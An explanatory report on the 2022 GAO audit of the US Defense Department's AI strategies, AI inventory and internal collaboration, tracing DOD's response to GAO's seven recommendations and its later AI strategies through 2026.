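# The 2022 GAO report on the US Defense Department's AI strategy, inventory and collaboration (GAO-22-105834)

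## What GAO was asked to examine and how its recommendations work

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-22-105834), published on 30 March 2022, examines how the Department of Defense (DOD) plans, counts and coordinates its work on AI. GAO found that DOD's AI strategies left out much of what GAO expects of a strategy, above all a full account of the resources needed and the risks. DOD's list of AI activities was incomplete, and it had no plan that covered all the work needed to complete the list. DOD also had not settled which of its organisations was responsible for what. GAO made seven recommendations, and DOD agreed with all of them. By the end of August 2026, GAO had closed six as implemented. The seventh, on roles and responsibilities, was still open, and DOD expected to finish that work by April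 2027.

The audit predates ChatGPT by eight months and mostly concerned older kinds of AI. DOD's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. In GAO's podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Defense Strategies. How is DOD Planning for It?* (2022), Brian Mazanec, the GAO director responsible for the audit, said DOD was using machine learning on video and satellite imagery and to process human language. He also said more than 2,000 DOD staff had used Game Changer, a tool that searches the department's own policy documents and finds connections between them.

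### GAO's powers and the committee's request

The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created GAO. It may investigate anything to do with the receipt and use of federal money and evaluate any programme the government runs under existing law. Agencies must give GAO the records it needs. If they refuse, GAO can go to court, according to its Agency Protocols, the rules for its dealings with the bodies it audits (GAO, 2019).

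The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*, a briefing for members of Congress, explains that a recommendation is a formal suggestion and that GAO has no authority to compel an agency to act. But GAO reports to Congress, which controls agencies' budgets and can change the laws they work under, so an agency often acts once GAO has reported a problem.

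Congress also mandates or requests about 95 percent of GAO's work, but does not tell it how to do the work or what answers to find, according to GAO (2025). The request can be a clause in a law or a letter from a member. In this case it was a passage in a committee report, the document in which a committee explains a bill to the full chamber. That report, the House Armed Services Committee's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), also known as House Report 116-442, accompanied that year's defence policy bill.

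GAO treats a committee report as a mandate, although the report is not a law. In its 2017 Congressional Protocols, GAO put committee reports in the same priority class as statutes, ahead of requests from committee leaders and individual members. A member who requests an audit can ask GAO to hold back the result for up to 30 days, but GAO's policy is to release mandated work to Congress and the public immediately.

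The committee asked GAO for a broad assessment of DOD's resources, capabilities and plans for AI. GAO narrowed the request to three questions: how far the 2018 AI strategy and its associated plans had the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy, how far DOD had identified and reported its AI activities, and how far DOD's organisations collaborated on those activities.

### The audit and its two versions

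GAO did the work from September 2020 to February 2022. It reviewed material dating back to 2017, when DOD set up Project Maven, a team that uses AI to extract usable intelligence from the department's huge stock of data. GAO staff read laws, executive orders and strategies, interviewed officials across the department, and surveyed 39 organisations involved in DOD's AI work. Because a single official could not speak for an organisation as large as the Army, GAO sent some organisations several questionnaires. It sent 61 in all and got 54 back.

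GAO chose criteria for each question. It assessed the strategies against ten characteristics drawn from its earlier work and the federal standards for internal control, which are general rules on how agencies should run themselves. It compared the inventory with the same standards, and the plans for improving the inventory with its guide to Agile, a method of building software in short steps. It assessed collaboration against seven practices from a 2012 GAO report.

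All of these are tests of management. GAO made no finding on whether any DOD system was safe, lawful or effective. Ethics and risk are among the ten characteristics, but GAO checked for them in documents, not in how the systems behaved. It gave the 2018 strategy full marks for ethical values because the strategy made military ethics and AI safety one of its areas of work.

GAO examined DOD's management of AI because it was concerned that different parts of the department would duplicate work, and that neither Congress nor DOD's leaders had complete information on the department's AI activities and spending. GAO addressed some topics outside the three questions in other work. In February 2022 it published a separate report on AI for weapon systems, prompted by a Senate committee report, which covered the state of the capabilities themselves. The House committee had also asked about the effects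 and risks of AI in the nuclear mission, and GAO left that question for separate work.

GAO produced two versions of the audit. The first, issued on 16 February 2022, is not public because DOD considered some of its contents sensitive. GAO removed those parts and published the rest six weeks later. Both versions address the same questions with the same methods.

Everything cut from the public report concerns the second question, on DOD's AI inventory. GAO left out the method DOD used to build the inventory and DOD's plans for the next phases. Readers can see that the inventory listed 685 budget accounts and missed whole categories of activity, but they cannot check how DOD arrived at that number or judge whether its plans for filling the gaps were likely to work. DOD decided what to withhold, even though it was the agency being audited, because GAO's protocols let the agency that owns the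 information determine whether a draft is sensitive. The public report still includes GAO's main criticism that the inventory was incomplete and the plan for finishing it did not cover the whole programme.

### One office replaces another

Responsibility for most of the recommendations fell to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which would soon cease to exist. DOD had set it up in June 2018 to speed up the adoption of AI across the department. Its budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. The JAIC built its own AI tools at first, but over time it moved towards helping the rest of DOD build them, with technical services, expertise and support in buying. Under the defence act for fiscal 2021, its director began reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official, and gained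 the authority to commit up to $75 million to new contracts through fiscal 2025.

The JAIC always held only part of DOD's AI funding. DOD requested $874 million for AI development for fiscal 2022, up from $841 million the year before. A JAIC official told GAO that these requests did not show the department's total AI investment.

On 8 December 2021, with the audit nearly finished, the Deputy Secretary ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office, also called the CDAO, was to succeed the JAIC. JAIC officials told GAO that month that this was a change in reporting lines. On 1 February 2022 the Deputy Secretary announced that the CDAO had reached initial operating capability, meaning it could start on a basic version of its job. When GAO's public report came out in March, DOD intended to close the JAIC by the end of the fiscal year in September.

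GAO therefore worded its recommendations to cover both offices. It addressed all seven to the Secretary of Defense. Six name both the JAIC and the CDAO, with the words "once established" in brackets for the CDAO, which meant that the tasks would not lapse when the JAIC ceased to exist. The fourth names neither office and leaves the task to the Deputy Secretary.

| No. | What GAO asked for | Status, end of August 2026 |
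|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidance to include all characteristics of a comprehensive strategy in future AI strategies | Closed as implemented |
| 2 | Written procedures, with timelines, for reviewing the AI strategy and the military services' annexes to it | Closed as implemented |
| 3 | A roadmap for the AI inventory and its budget data | Closed as implemented |
| 4 | Guidance that defines outcomes and monitors accountability, with key performance indicators | Closed as implemented |
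| 5 | A roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for building and testing AI | Closed as implemented |
| 6 | A timeline and guidance for common AI terminology | Closed as implemented |
| 7 | Guidance and agreements that define roles and responsibilities in AI collaboration | Open |

### From DOD's reply to closure

Before publishing a report, GAO gives the agency a chance to respond. After finishing their analysis, the auditors meet agency officials to confirm the key facts. They then send a draft, and the agency generally has 7 to 30 days to comment. GAO expects the comments to state a single position for the whole agency and explain any disagreement. It normally prints written comments in the final report.

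In a reply signed by its chief information officer, John Sherman, DOD said it was "in general agreement" with the report and concurred with all seven recommendations. But on four of them (3, 4, 5 and 7), it said only that it would work out what to do after the CDAO reached full operational capability, which the Deputy Secretary's December memo had set for 1 June 2022. DOD had a fair reason to wait, since the office that would do the work barely existed, but it had agreed to these four recommendations without a plan for carrying them out.

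DOD gave slightly more detail in its other three responses. It said it would try to build features of GAO's AI accountability framework, a 2021 guide to the responsible use of AI in government, into its future strategies. It would also seek to adopt a common definition of AI after finishing a new AI strategy, which it then expected to do in 2022. DOD wanted the second recommendation to refer to the military departments instead of the military services, which the draft had named. The Department of the Air Force preferred this wording because it would let its Secretary choose between one annex for the whole department and separate ones for the Air Force and the Space Force. The final recommendation refers to the departments.

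After GAO publishes a report, the head of the agency has 180 days to tell GAO and the relevant committees of Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do in response to its recommendations. GAO staff then question officials and collect documents to verify that the agency is taking the recommended actions and, "to the extent possible", that the actions are having the desired results. A recommendation stays open until GAO closes it as implemented or not implemented.

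Agencies have implemented about 75 percent of GAO's past recommendations within four years, according to *Recommendations*, the web page where GAO tracks them. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 5,000 recommendations across the government that were open in October 2026. DOD has implemented six of its seven in nearly four and a half years, which looks slightly better than the usual rate, but with so few recommendations the difference is less than one recommendation.

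GAO also counts a recommendation as implemented if the agency does something different that "in substance meets the intent", and GAO decides whether it has. GAO applied this rule broadly to the fifth recommendation, which asked for a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation. DOD later stopped supporting that platform and turned to alternatives, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, partly because a DOD memo stated that people across the department had tested and adopted the replacements. A stricter rule would probably have achieved little beyond a roadmap for a platform that DOD no longer wanted. But closing a recommendation as implemented means only that GAO judged DOD to have done enough to meet its purpose, and the quality of the evidence for that judgement varies a lot among the six.

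## Writing a complete AI strategy and measuring its results

GAO first assessed whether DOD's AI strategies contained what a strategy needs. It found gaps, which led to recommendation 1, on the contents of future strategies, and recommendation 2, on reviewing them. Recommendation 4, on measuring results, came from GAO's findings on collaboration, but DOD responded to all three with the same two documents, a new strategy in 2023 and 2024 guidance for carrying it out.

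### The ten characteristics and the scores

GAO calls a strategy comprehensive if it has ten characteristics, none of which is specific to AI. Seven are planning elements that go back to a 1997 GAO report on agencies' strategic plans, and GAO had used them in a 2013 audit of how DOD tracks supplies in transit. The other three (ethical values, workforce and risk) are principles from the federal standards for internal control.

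Two GAO analysts rated whether each document included each characteristic fully, partially or not at all. A third analyst then adjudicated their ratings without knowing who they were, and the three discussed any discrepancies until they agreed. The 2018 AI strategy is classified Secret, but DOD issued an unclassified summary in 2019, and GAO scored the two as one document.

GAO also scored nine associated plans. Four covered the whole department: its AI governance plan, digital modernisation strategy, data strategy and AI education strategy. The other five came from the military services. The Air Force and Marine Corps each wrote an annex to the 2018 strategy, the Army had its own AI strategy, and the Navy had an annex and a document called *Strategic Vectors*.

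| Characteristic | What GAO looked for | 2018 strategy | Nine plans (full / partial / absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The strategy's main purpose | Full | 8 / 0 / 1 |
| Problem definition, scope and methodology | The issues, what the strategy covers and how its authors developed it | Partial | 2 / 6 / 1 |
| Goals and objectives | The overall results DOD wants | Full | 9 / 0 / 0 |
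| Activities, milestones and performance measures | Steps towards those results and ways to gauge progress | Partial | 1 / 8 / 0 |
| Resources and investments | Costs, and the people, technology and money required | Partial | 0 / 5 / 4 |
| Organisational roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who manages and oversees the work, and how they coordinate | Partial | 7 / 1 / 1 |
| Key external factors | Conditions outside DOD's control that could affect its goals | Partial | 0 / 3 / 6 |
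| Ethical values | A commitment to integrity and ethics | Full | 6 / 2 / 1 |
| Workforce | A commitment to recruit, develop and keep competent people | Full | 8 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk | Risks to the objectives, with analysis and a response | Partial | 0 / 4 / 5 |
| Total | | 4 full, 6 partial | 41 / 30 / 19 |

For example, GAO rated the 2018 strategy "partial" on risk because it listed risks related to AI but did not explain how DOD would reduce or respond to them.

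GAO made 90 ratings across the nine plans: 41 full, 30 partial and 19 absent. No plan fully covered resources, external factors or risk, and those three characteristics account for 15 of the 19 absent ratings. The plans were mostly clear about what DOD wanted and who would do it, but much less clear about what it would cost and what could go wrong, which Congress would need to know before funding the work.

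The scores measure what a document contains, which doesn't guarantee that it is any good. All nine plans got at least partial credit for activities, milestones and performance measures, including the Navy's annex, even though a Navy official told GAO that some of the actions in it were proposals that the Navy never carried out. The partial rating is also very broad. The 2018 strategy got it for external factors because the summary discussed adversaries' progress in military AI, although it left out other factors that GAO considered relevant, such as technological challenges.

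### Why the plans had gaps

Several officials told GAO that it had been too early to include more in the strategies. A Navy official said the service had not fielded enough AI to have the data it needed to determine risk. The Air Force said it could not identify external factors because its AI work had barely begun, and Marine Corps officials considered their AI work too immature for milestones and performance measures. A JAIC official said DOD had not determined the resources it needed when it issued the 2018 strategy.

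Other officials said the missing details belonged elsewhere. An Army official said that Army strategies do not typically contain performance measures, which usually go in an execute order, the document that directs units to carry out a plan. An official in the Chief Information Officer's office said that senior governing bodies might already be dealing with resources and external factors. The Air Force left the methodology out of its annex because the annex followed the structure of the 2018 strategy, which had no methodology section either.

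The Army has a decent reason for leaving measures out of its strategy. If they are in a separate order, the omission does little harm, though GAO would still count them as missing because its analysts rated each document by itself. The Navy's reason is weaker because GAO's standard concerns risks to a strategy's objectives, and a planner can foresee risks such as a shortage of engineers or a late contract before any AI is in the field.

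GAO responded that a strategy should lay the foundation for later plans and show how an agency will reach its goals. It also found that DOD had given the services little guidance on what to include in their annexes. The 2018 strategy told them to discuss its objectives but did not ask for the other characteristics of a complete strategy. A September 2018 memo from the Deputy Secretary ordered the annexes without specifying their contents. A Navy official said the services had received no other guidance. An official in the Chief Information Officer's office asked around and checked the classified strategy, but did not know of any either.

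This explanation fits the scores, since different organisations' plans had the same gaps. But the officials could also be right that it was too early, and better guidance would not have given DOD cost figures it had not yet worked out.

### What GAO asked for

In recommendation 1, GAO asked the Deputy Secretary to issue guidance that future AI strategies and plans should include all ten characteristics, and that the people writing them should consider the governance practices in GAO's AI accountability framework.

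GAO published that framework in June 2021, after consulting experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofit groups. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each has practices for agencies that use AI, with questions to ask and procedures for auditors to follow. GAO did not score DOD's plans against the framework because DOD had published them before the framework came out. But it noted that the framework's governance practices overlap with some of the ten characteristics, and named clear goals, roles and responsibilities, values, workforce, stakeholder involvement and risk management. Costs and external factors are not on that list, although no DOD plan had fully covered either.

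Recommendation 2 dealt with keeping the strategies current. Neither the law that ordered the 2018 strategy nor the memo that ordered the annexes required periodic reviews, so the services decided for themselves whether to update their annexes. The Air Force was drafting a replacement, the Army planned no revision, and the Navy regularly updated *Strategic Vectors* but had no plans to update its annex. GAO contrasted this with the National Defense Strategy, which DOD must by law update at least every four years. In the years between, DOD must assess how the strategy is being carried out and whether it needs revision.

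GAO wanted DOD to do something similar for AI by writing procedures, with timelines, for assessing how the strategy and its annexes were being implemented and whether they needed revision. The wording change DOD had requested, to "military departments", affected only whom the Deputy Secretary should consult. The annexes to be reviewed were still called "military service annexes".

Recommendation 4 came from the part of the audit on collaboration. GAO found that DOD had no performance measures or milestones for its collaboration on AI, and one official who answered its survey said that some joint projects had no milestones. The JAIC was developing key performance indicators, the main measures an organisation uses to track its progress, and expected to report figures by December 2021. GAO asked for guidance on AI activities in general, not just collaboration, that would define outcomes, monitor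 accountability and include such indicators.

### The 2023 strategy and its guidance

JAIC officials had expected a new AI strategy in the summer of 2022, but the Department of Defense did not release it until November 2023. The *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced both the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. A month after its release, GAO director Alissa Czyz said in DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon's revamped AI strategy* (2023) that all seven recommendations were still open. GAO planned to analyse the new strategy early in 2024.

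DOD's 2018 strategy emphasised central infrastructure for building AI. By 2023 the department thought commercial tools had made decentralised development practical, so it left much of the work to its components (the services, commands and agencies). Each component had 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy, and was to adapt the work to the state of its own data.

The 2023 strategy has five intended outcomes:

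- better awareness of the battlefield
- adaptable planning of forces
- fast, precise and resilient "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it
- resilient supply and support
- efficient business operations

The strategy also has six goals, on data, capabilities, governance, infrastructure, partnerships and staff. DOD set no numerical targets for the outcomes. It wrote that performance indicators "will be established", and that later guidance would explain how the CDAO and the components would agree on them. The CDAO was also to review the strategy every year and report the results through the CDAO Council, a group of senior officials from across the department.

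DOD did more to address risk than it had in 2018. The new strategy has a section on managing risk, mainly by releasing software in small steps and learning from users, so that each release reduces the risk a little. DOD also planned to reduce the risk of bias by improving its data. Resources remained a gap. DOD admitted that AI's unpredictable development made resource planning hard and told components to find flexible ways to fund the work, but it did not estimate the cost.

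The guidance followed in March 2024, according to GAO. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy* had earlier reported that it would be a set of best practices, not a traditional implementation plan. However, in an evaluation of the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy, the DoD Inspector General (2024) described the guidance as still a draft in June 2024. The CDAO replied that it had emailed the guidance to data leaders across the department and was already following it, and that no formal signature was necessary. It later gave the inspectors a final version.

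### What GAO accepted

GAO has since closed all three recommendations as implemented, but in each case DOD did something narrower than GAO had asked for.

The gap is widest for recommendation 1. GAO had asked for guidance on what every future AI strategy and plan should contain. It closed the recommendation mainly because the 2023 strategy included the four principles of the accountability framework, which "overlap with the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy". But the overlap GAO described in 2022 did not include costs or external factors. GAO also cited DOD's instructions to components, but the ones it described concern security procedures and policies on combining and classifying data, not estimating what a plan will cost.

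The services still write such plans. In July 2026, the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a new department-wide strategy, effective immediately. Recommendation 1 was meant to improve this kind of document.

GAO closed recommendation 2 because the 2024 guidance set out a process for deciding each year whether the strategy needed updating. GAO had also asked for reviews of the services' annexes, but it did not mention them when it explained the closure.

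DOD defined outcomes in response to recommendation 4. GAO had also asked for guidance that "includes AI key performance indicators", but it accepted a process for developing and assessing them. There is a case for this, since indicators imposed from the top might not suit components with very different data and missions, and DOD could revise agreed indicators as the technology changed. But DOD cannot use the process to measure results until it has chosen indicators. The DoD Inspector General found that by mid-May 2024 a working group with members from 44 DOD organisations had met twice and had a work plan for developing metrics, but had not yet reported to the CDAO Council on which measures it would use.

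### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued another AI strategy, a six-page memo to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). DOD has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

The strategy centers on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three are for warfighting. Swarm Forge is a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, Agent Network develops AI agents for planning and managing battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant is on deterrence. The last two are for everyday work. GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents develops agents for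 office tasks. The official announcement, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, also presents the strategy as a plan to expand computing and recruit technical staff.

Each project has a single leader and must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Its intended users must give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth gave the services, commands and agencies 30 days to choose at least three projects of their own to follow these. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

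The ratings below are not GAO's. They come from applying its definitions to the unclassified memo, and leave out the classified annex.

| Characteristic | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Full | Clear purpose: an "AI-first" force |
| Problem definition, scope and methodology | Partial | Clear problem and scope; no account of how the authors developed the strategy |
| Goals and objectives | Full | Faster use of AI in combat, intelligence and administration |
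| Activities, milestones and performance measures | Partial | Detailed tasks and deadlines; most measures left for the CDAO to define |
| Resources and investments | Partial | Sources of money, computing and staff; no costs |
| Organisational roles, responsibilities and coordination | Full | Specific tasks for named offices, with monthly reporting |
| Key external factors | Partial | Adversaries and the pace of commercial AI, but little else |
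| Ethical values | Partial | Lawful use and objective models; no mention of the AI ethical principles DOD adopted in 2020 |
| Workforce | Full | Special hiring and pay powers; talent plans due in 60 days |
| Risk | Partial | A judgement that delay is the greater risk; few safeguards against the others |

That makes four full and six partial ratings, the same total as GAO gave the 2018 strategy. Roles have moved up to full and ethical values down to partial. Some of these ratings are debatable, especially the one for activities, because the 2026 memo has far more deadlines than most documents of its kind. The totals are identical even though the two strategies differ greatly in their attitude to risk, which shows how little such a score captures. In 2018, DOD made leadership in AI safety one of its areas of work. In 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the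 risks of imperfect alignment". GAO's definition would allow an official to respond to a risk by identifying it, analysing it and deciding to accept it, but the memo contains very little analysis to support that decision.

With the new strategy, Hegseth also told the CDAO to set metrics for the speed of deployment, the use of AI systems and their effect on missions, and to make deployment speed a focus of the projects' monthly reports. Future funding is to depend mainly on the metrics for use and effect. If DOD follows through, these measures will have more influence than anything GAO asked for in recommendation 4. But this was at least the third time DOD had announced measures it had yet to work out, after the JAIC's indicators in 2021 and those in the 2023 strategy.

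There appears to be no public evidence that DOD has used the annual review that GAO accepted for recommendation 2. The closest evidence is a plan described in the DoD Inspector General's evaluation, which concerned progress more than revision. CDAO officials expected the working group to report on progress to the CDAO Council at the end of September 2024 and every year after that. Hegseth's memo orders the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new directives, but does not mention the review or the 2023 strategy. In October 2026, GAO still described the 2023 strategy as directing components' work, so DOD may now have two AI strategies in force.

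## Planning the AI inventory and the shared development platform

DOD's strategies lacked full cost figures, and the department had no complete list of the AI it was already paying for. The JAIC was building that list and, separately, a shared development platform called the Joint Common Foundation. GAO found that neither project had a plan covering all the work from start to finish, and it recommended one for the inventory (recommendation 3) and one for the platform (recommendation 5).

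### Why military AI is hard to count

DOD can list a ship or a tank as a separate item, but AI is usually part of something else, such as software that picks out targets in a drone's video. According to GAO, the JAIC told Congress that this made AI investments hard to track.

The budget has the same problem. In its companion report on AI for weapon systems, GAO cited a DOD official who said AI was typically part of a programme and that budget documents did not separate its funding from the rest. If the Navy buys a sonar system that uses machine learning, for example, the budget may show the cost of the sonar but not how much of it is for machine learning.

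GAO's survey also found that DOD's organisations did not define AI consistently or use a consistent method to identify, track or report it. Two offices with similar software could therefore give different answers when asked if they had any AI.

DOD had one relevant reporting system, under which the Chief Information Officer required organisations to report AI projects for the department's information technology budget. But DOD's financial rules exempted spending embedded in weapon systems, the services' force structure and many other programmes, because it was "not readily identifiable in the budget". The system therefore probably missed much of the AI closest to combat.

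### What Congress ordered and what the JAIC found

In December 2020, in a statement accompanying the government's spending law for fiscal 2021, Congress gave the JAIC's director 120 days to produce an inventory of all DOD's AI activities. Lawmakers supported the work but were concerned about "a lack of coordination among the myriad of AI programs". For each programme, they wanted to know:

- where it appeared in the budget
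- its current and planned funding
- any partners in universities or industry
- any organisation due to take over the technology after development

The JAIC started work on the baseline inventory in January 2021 and sent it to Congress in April. It compiled the inventory by searching DOD's unclassified budget documents covering research and development and procurement.

The JAIC sorted what it found into three categories: core AI, AI enabled and AI enabling. It took them from a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. GAO's public report omits the definitions as sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell why the JAIC put an activity in a given category.

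The inventory contained 685 "project and line item accounts" with AI-related activities. Only 135 of these activities were in the information technology budget for fiscal 2021, so about 80 percent of the list came from outside the reporting system DOD already had. GAO published a breakdown in the companion report:

| Part of DOD | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
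| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force, including Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other DOD organisations | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

These figures count budget entries, so they are a poor measure of how much AI each service has. An account with a small AI component counts the same as one devoted entirely to AI, so the table does not show that the Army was doing nearly three times as much AI work as the Air Force. GAO's companion report called the entries "projects", but "accounts" is safer because one account may pay for several AI activities.

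About 88 percent of the entries were for research and development, a skew that Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) put in its headline. The headline is accurate for the list, but the list could not include AI that DOD ran with operating money, because the JAIC had searched only the research and procurement budgets. GAO also had evidence of this skew from officials at the JAIC and the services, who said most of DOD's advanced AI for warfighting was still in development.

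### What the inventory left out

The JAIC told Congress that the inventory was incomplete. The inventory left out all classified activities and everything funded through operations and maintenance, the part of the budget that pays for day-to-day costs. The omissions included the JAIC's own operating budget.

The cause in both cases was that DOD had not fully converted the relevant budget documents into machine-readable form. JAIC officials expected to find more AI once they could search these documents, but they could not estimate how much. The 685 accounts were little help in making an estimate, since there was no reason to think AI would be equally common in classified or operating budgets.

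The inventory also had no figure for DOD's total spending on AI. It did not show which projects were related or addressed similar problems, or what the AI was for, such as combat or logistics. This was a serious gap because Congress had ordered the inventory out of concern about coordination. Congress could see that the Army had 232 accounts and the Navy had 215, but not whether any of them funded the same work.

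### A database without a complete plan

To fill these gaps, the JAIC planned a database called the DOD AI Inventory Portfolio Analytics Tool. It would catalogue AI budget data and include a web form to collect information from organisations across the department. Contractors were to build it on Advana (short for Advancing Analytics), DOD's department-wide data analysis platform. The Comptroller's office managed Advana, which at least 20,000 staff in 42 DOD organisations were using by October 2021, according to a JAIC official.

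The JAIC aimed to have the database's core functions and the second phase of the inventory ready by December 2021. It planned to meet Congress's remaining requirements, including better information on contracts with industry and universities, by August 2022, and to keep improving the database for two to three years. But the official in charge of the project warned that the second inventory might also reach Congress incomplete.

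In October 2021, the contractors issued a roadmap for the database. It covered nothing after December 2021, although the JAIC expected the project to last for years. It gave estimated delivery dates but not how long each task would take. Without durations, a manager cannot tell when a task has to start, and may not notice that it is late until the delivery date has passed.

GAO asked for a high-level plan that followed the best practices for an integrated master schedule, which is a single schedule for all the work a programme needs, whether government staff, contractors or others do it. The schedule links tasks that depend on each other, so when one changes, the forecast dates for the others update automatically. For example, DOD might have to convert its classified budget documents before it can search them for AI. If the conversion takes three months longer than planned, the schedule should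 show a later date for the search and for any total that depends on it.

Including both government and contractor work was especially important because even if the contractors delivered a working database on time, DOD's inventory would still be incomplete unless the department supplied the missing data.

The contractors were using Agile. Under GAO's guide to that method, teams should define the overall goal and outline the work needed to reach it, but they need to plan only the next step in detail and can change the details later. A detailed three-year plan would defeat the purpose of building software in short steps. The inventory was well suited to an early outline because Congress had specified its contents in advance. For example, the JAIC knew it would have to extract AI spending from classified budgets, even if it did not yet know how.

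### The Joint Common Foundation

DOD's AI programmes used to build their own computing platforms from scratch. In its 2018 strategy, the department planned a common foundation instead, and the JAIC began developing the Joint Common Foundation in 2019. The platform was to offer cloud computing, open-source and commercial tools for building AI, and shared data and algorithms. A DOD official described it to GAO as an "AI sandbox" in which one organisation could use data from another's application to develop its own.

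The JAIC launched the first version of the platform in March 2021 on Amazon's cloud service and added Microsoft's in May. Anyone with a DOD identity card could join, but the platform could handle only unclassified work.

By July 2021 the platform had 100 users and seven projects in development, according to GAO. That is small for a department-wide platform, though it had been open for only four months. The JAIC was relying on word of mouth while it prepared a communication plan. These numbers probably understate interest in the platform, since 12 of the 39 organisations in GAO's survey named it among their most important joint activities with the JAIC.

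The Army had started building its own platform, Coeus, before the JAIC began the Joint Common Foundation, and it intended to link the two later. The JAIC used the Air Force's cloud service and software development service for parts of its platform. DOD had not decided which organisations, if any, would have to use the Joint Common Foundation.

The platform also had no date for full operation. JAIC officials said the idea of full operation was still evolving under Agile. They planned to add classified information by 2023, but budget and contract problems and the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed the work. One of those problems was DOD's cancellation in July 2021 of a large cloud-computing contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, reportedly worth $10 billion over ten years. DOD had intended to finish a roadmap for the platform by August 2021 but still had not finished it in November.

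GAO wanted the roadmap to include every requirement and milestone for developing the platform and bringing users on to it. Getting users mattered as much as building the platform, because DOD would save little if the services kept building their own. The inventory could have helped bring in users. The JAIC's director suggested using it as a reference catalogue for the platform, and another senior official thought it could serve as a customer list. The more AI projects the inventory missed, the less useful it would be for either purpose.

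### How GAO closed the two recommendations

CDAO officials first told GAO they would produce a roadmap for the inventory by the end of 2022. The recommendation was still open in December 2023, so they either missed that date or produced something that did not satisfy GAO.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, then asked DOD for a plan to capture its AI investments, which superseded the original plan. DOD's response included a high-level roadmap with requirements, activities, milestones and, unlike the contractors' 2021 roadmap, durations. GAO decided that this met the intent of recommendation 3 and closed the recommendation.

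The closure is good evidence that DOD eventually wrote the kind of plan GAO wanted, although it did so for someone else. It is much weaker evidence about the inventory, because GAO did not say in explaining its decision whether DOD had followed the roadmap or how much of the missing information it had collected. The White House rescinded the executive order in January 2025, which removed the original reason for the request. It is unclear whether DOD ever completed the inventory, and it does not seem to have published its total AI spending.

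DOD's response to recommendation 5 had changed by January 2023, when officials told GAO that they had merged key areas of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana. They gave GAO a strategic roadmap for DOD's current and planned AI development tools, which they said included improvements to the process for taking on new users. This was close to what GAO had asked for, although the plan was now to absorb the platform into a larger one.

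GAO did not close the recommendation at that point. It also relied on the CDAO's September 2025 memo about the platform's replacements, and concluded that the roadmap and the replacements together gave DOD a way to track requirements and progress.

The alternatives may well help DOD's organisations share tools and avoid duplicating work, as the Joint Common Foundation was meant to. But the evidence that they work comes from the office that built them. In its explanation, GAO did not name the alternatives or say how many users or projects they have, so readers cannot tell whether they have more users than the 100 who had joined the Joint Common Foundation by July 2021. Readers also cannot tell whether the services have stopped building separate platforms.

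### What DOD counts now

CDAO officials told GAO that DOD had 378 reported AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which an organisation uses AI, such as Project Maven's detection of objects in images and video.

The 2021 inventory counted 685 accounts in the budget, while the newer figure of 378 counts use cases, so the lower number does not mean that DOD's use of AI has shrunk. Several use cases can share one account, and a single use case can draw money from more than one. Basic research may have an account long before anyone has a use for the results. An office that pays for a commercial chatbot with operating money has a use case, but the 2021 inventory would have missed it.

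Most other federal agencies must publish their AI use cases. A presidential order in December 2020 required agencies to list their unclassified and nonsensitive uses of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 put inventory requirements into law, including a requirement to share the lists with other agencies and the public. DOD is exempt from "certain statutory and public" reporting requirements, according to a July 2025 GAO report on generative AI. The budget office's public inventory for 2025 contained about 3,600 use cases but none from DOD, according to FedScoop.

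By comparison, 378 looks low for the largest federal department, though DOD may have counted differently. The civilian list includes pilot projects, uses not yet deployed and others already retired.

Publishing a full list of military AI could help an adversary work out what US forces can do. A restricted list for Congress does not carry the same risk. The JAIC sent its 2021 inventory report to Congress as controlled unclassified information, a label for material that is not secret but that the government does not release freely.

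The exemption also means that DOD's use cases get less outside checking. When GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies in 2023, it left out DOD because it had recently published other reports on the department's AI. GAO recommended that 15 of those agencies correct their inventories, and in its 2025 report it still found duplicate entries and empty fields. Publishing DOD's inventory would not have guaranteed an accurate count, but it would have let outsiders look for mistakes.

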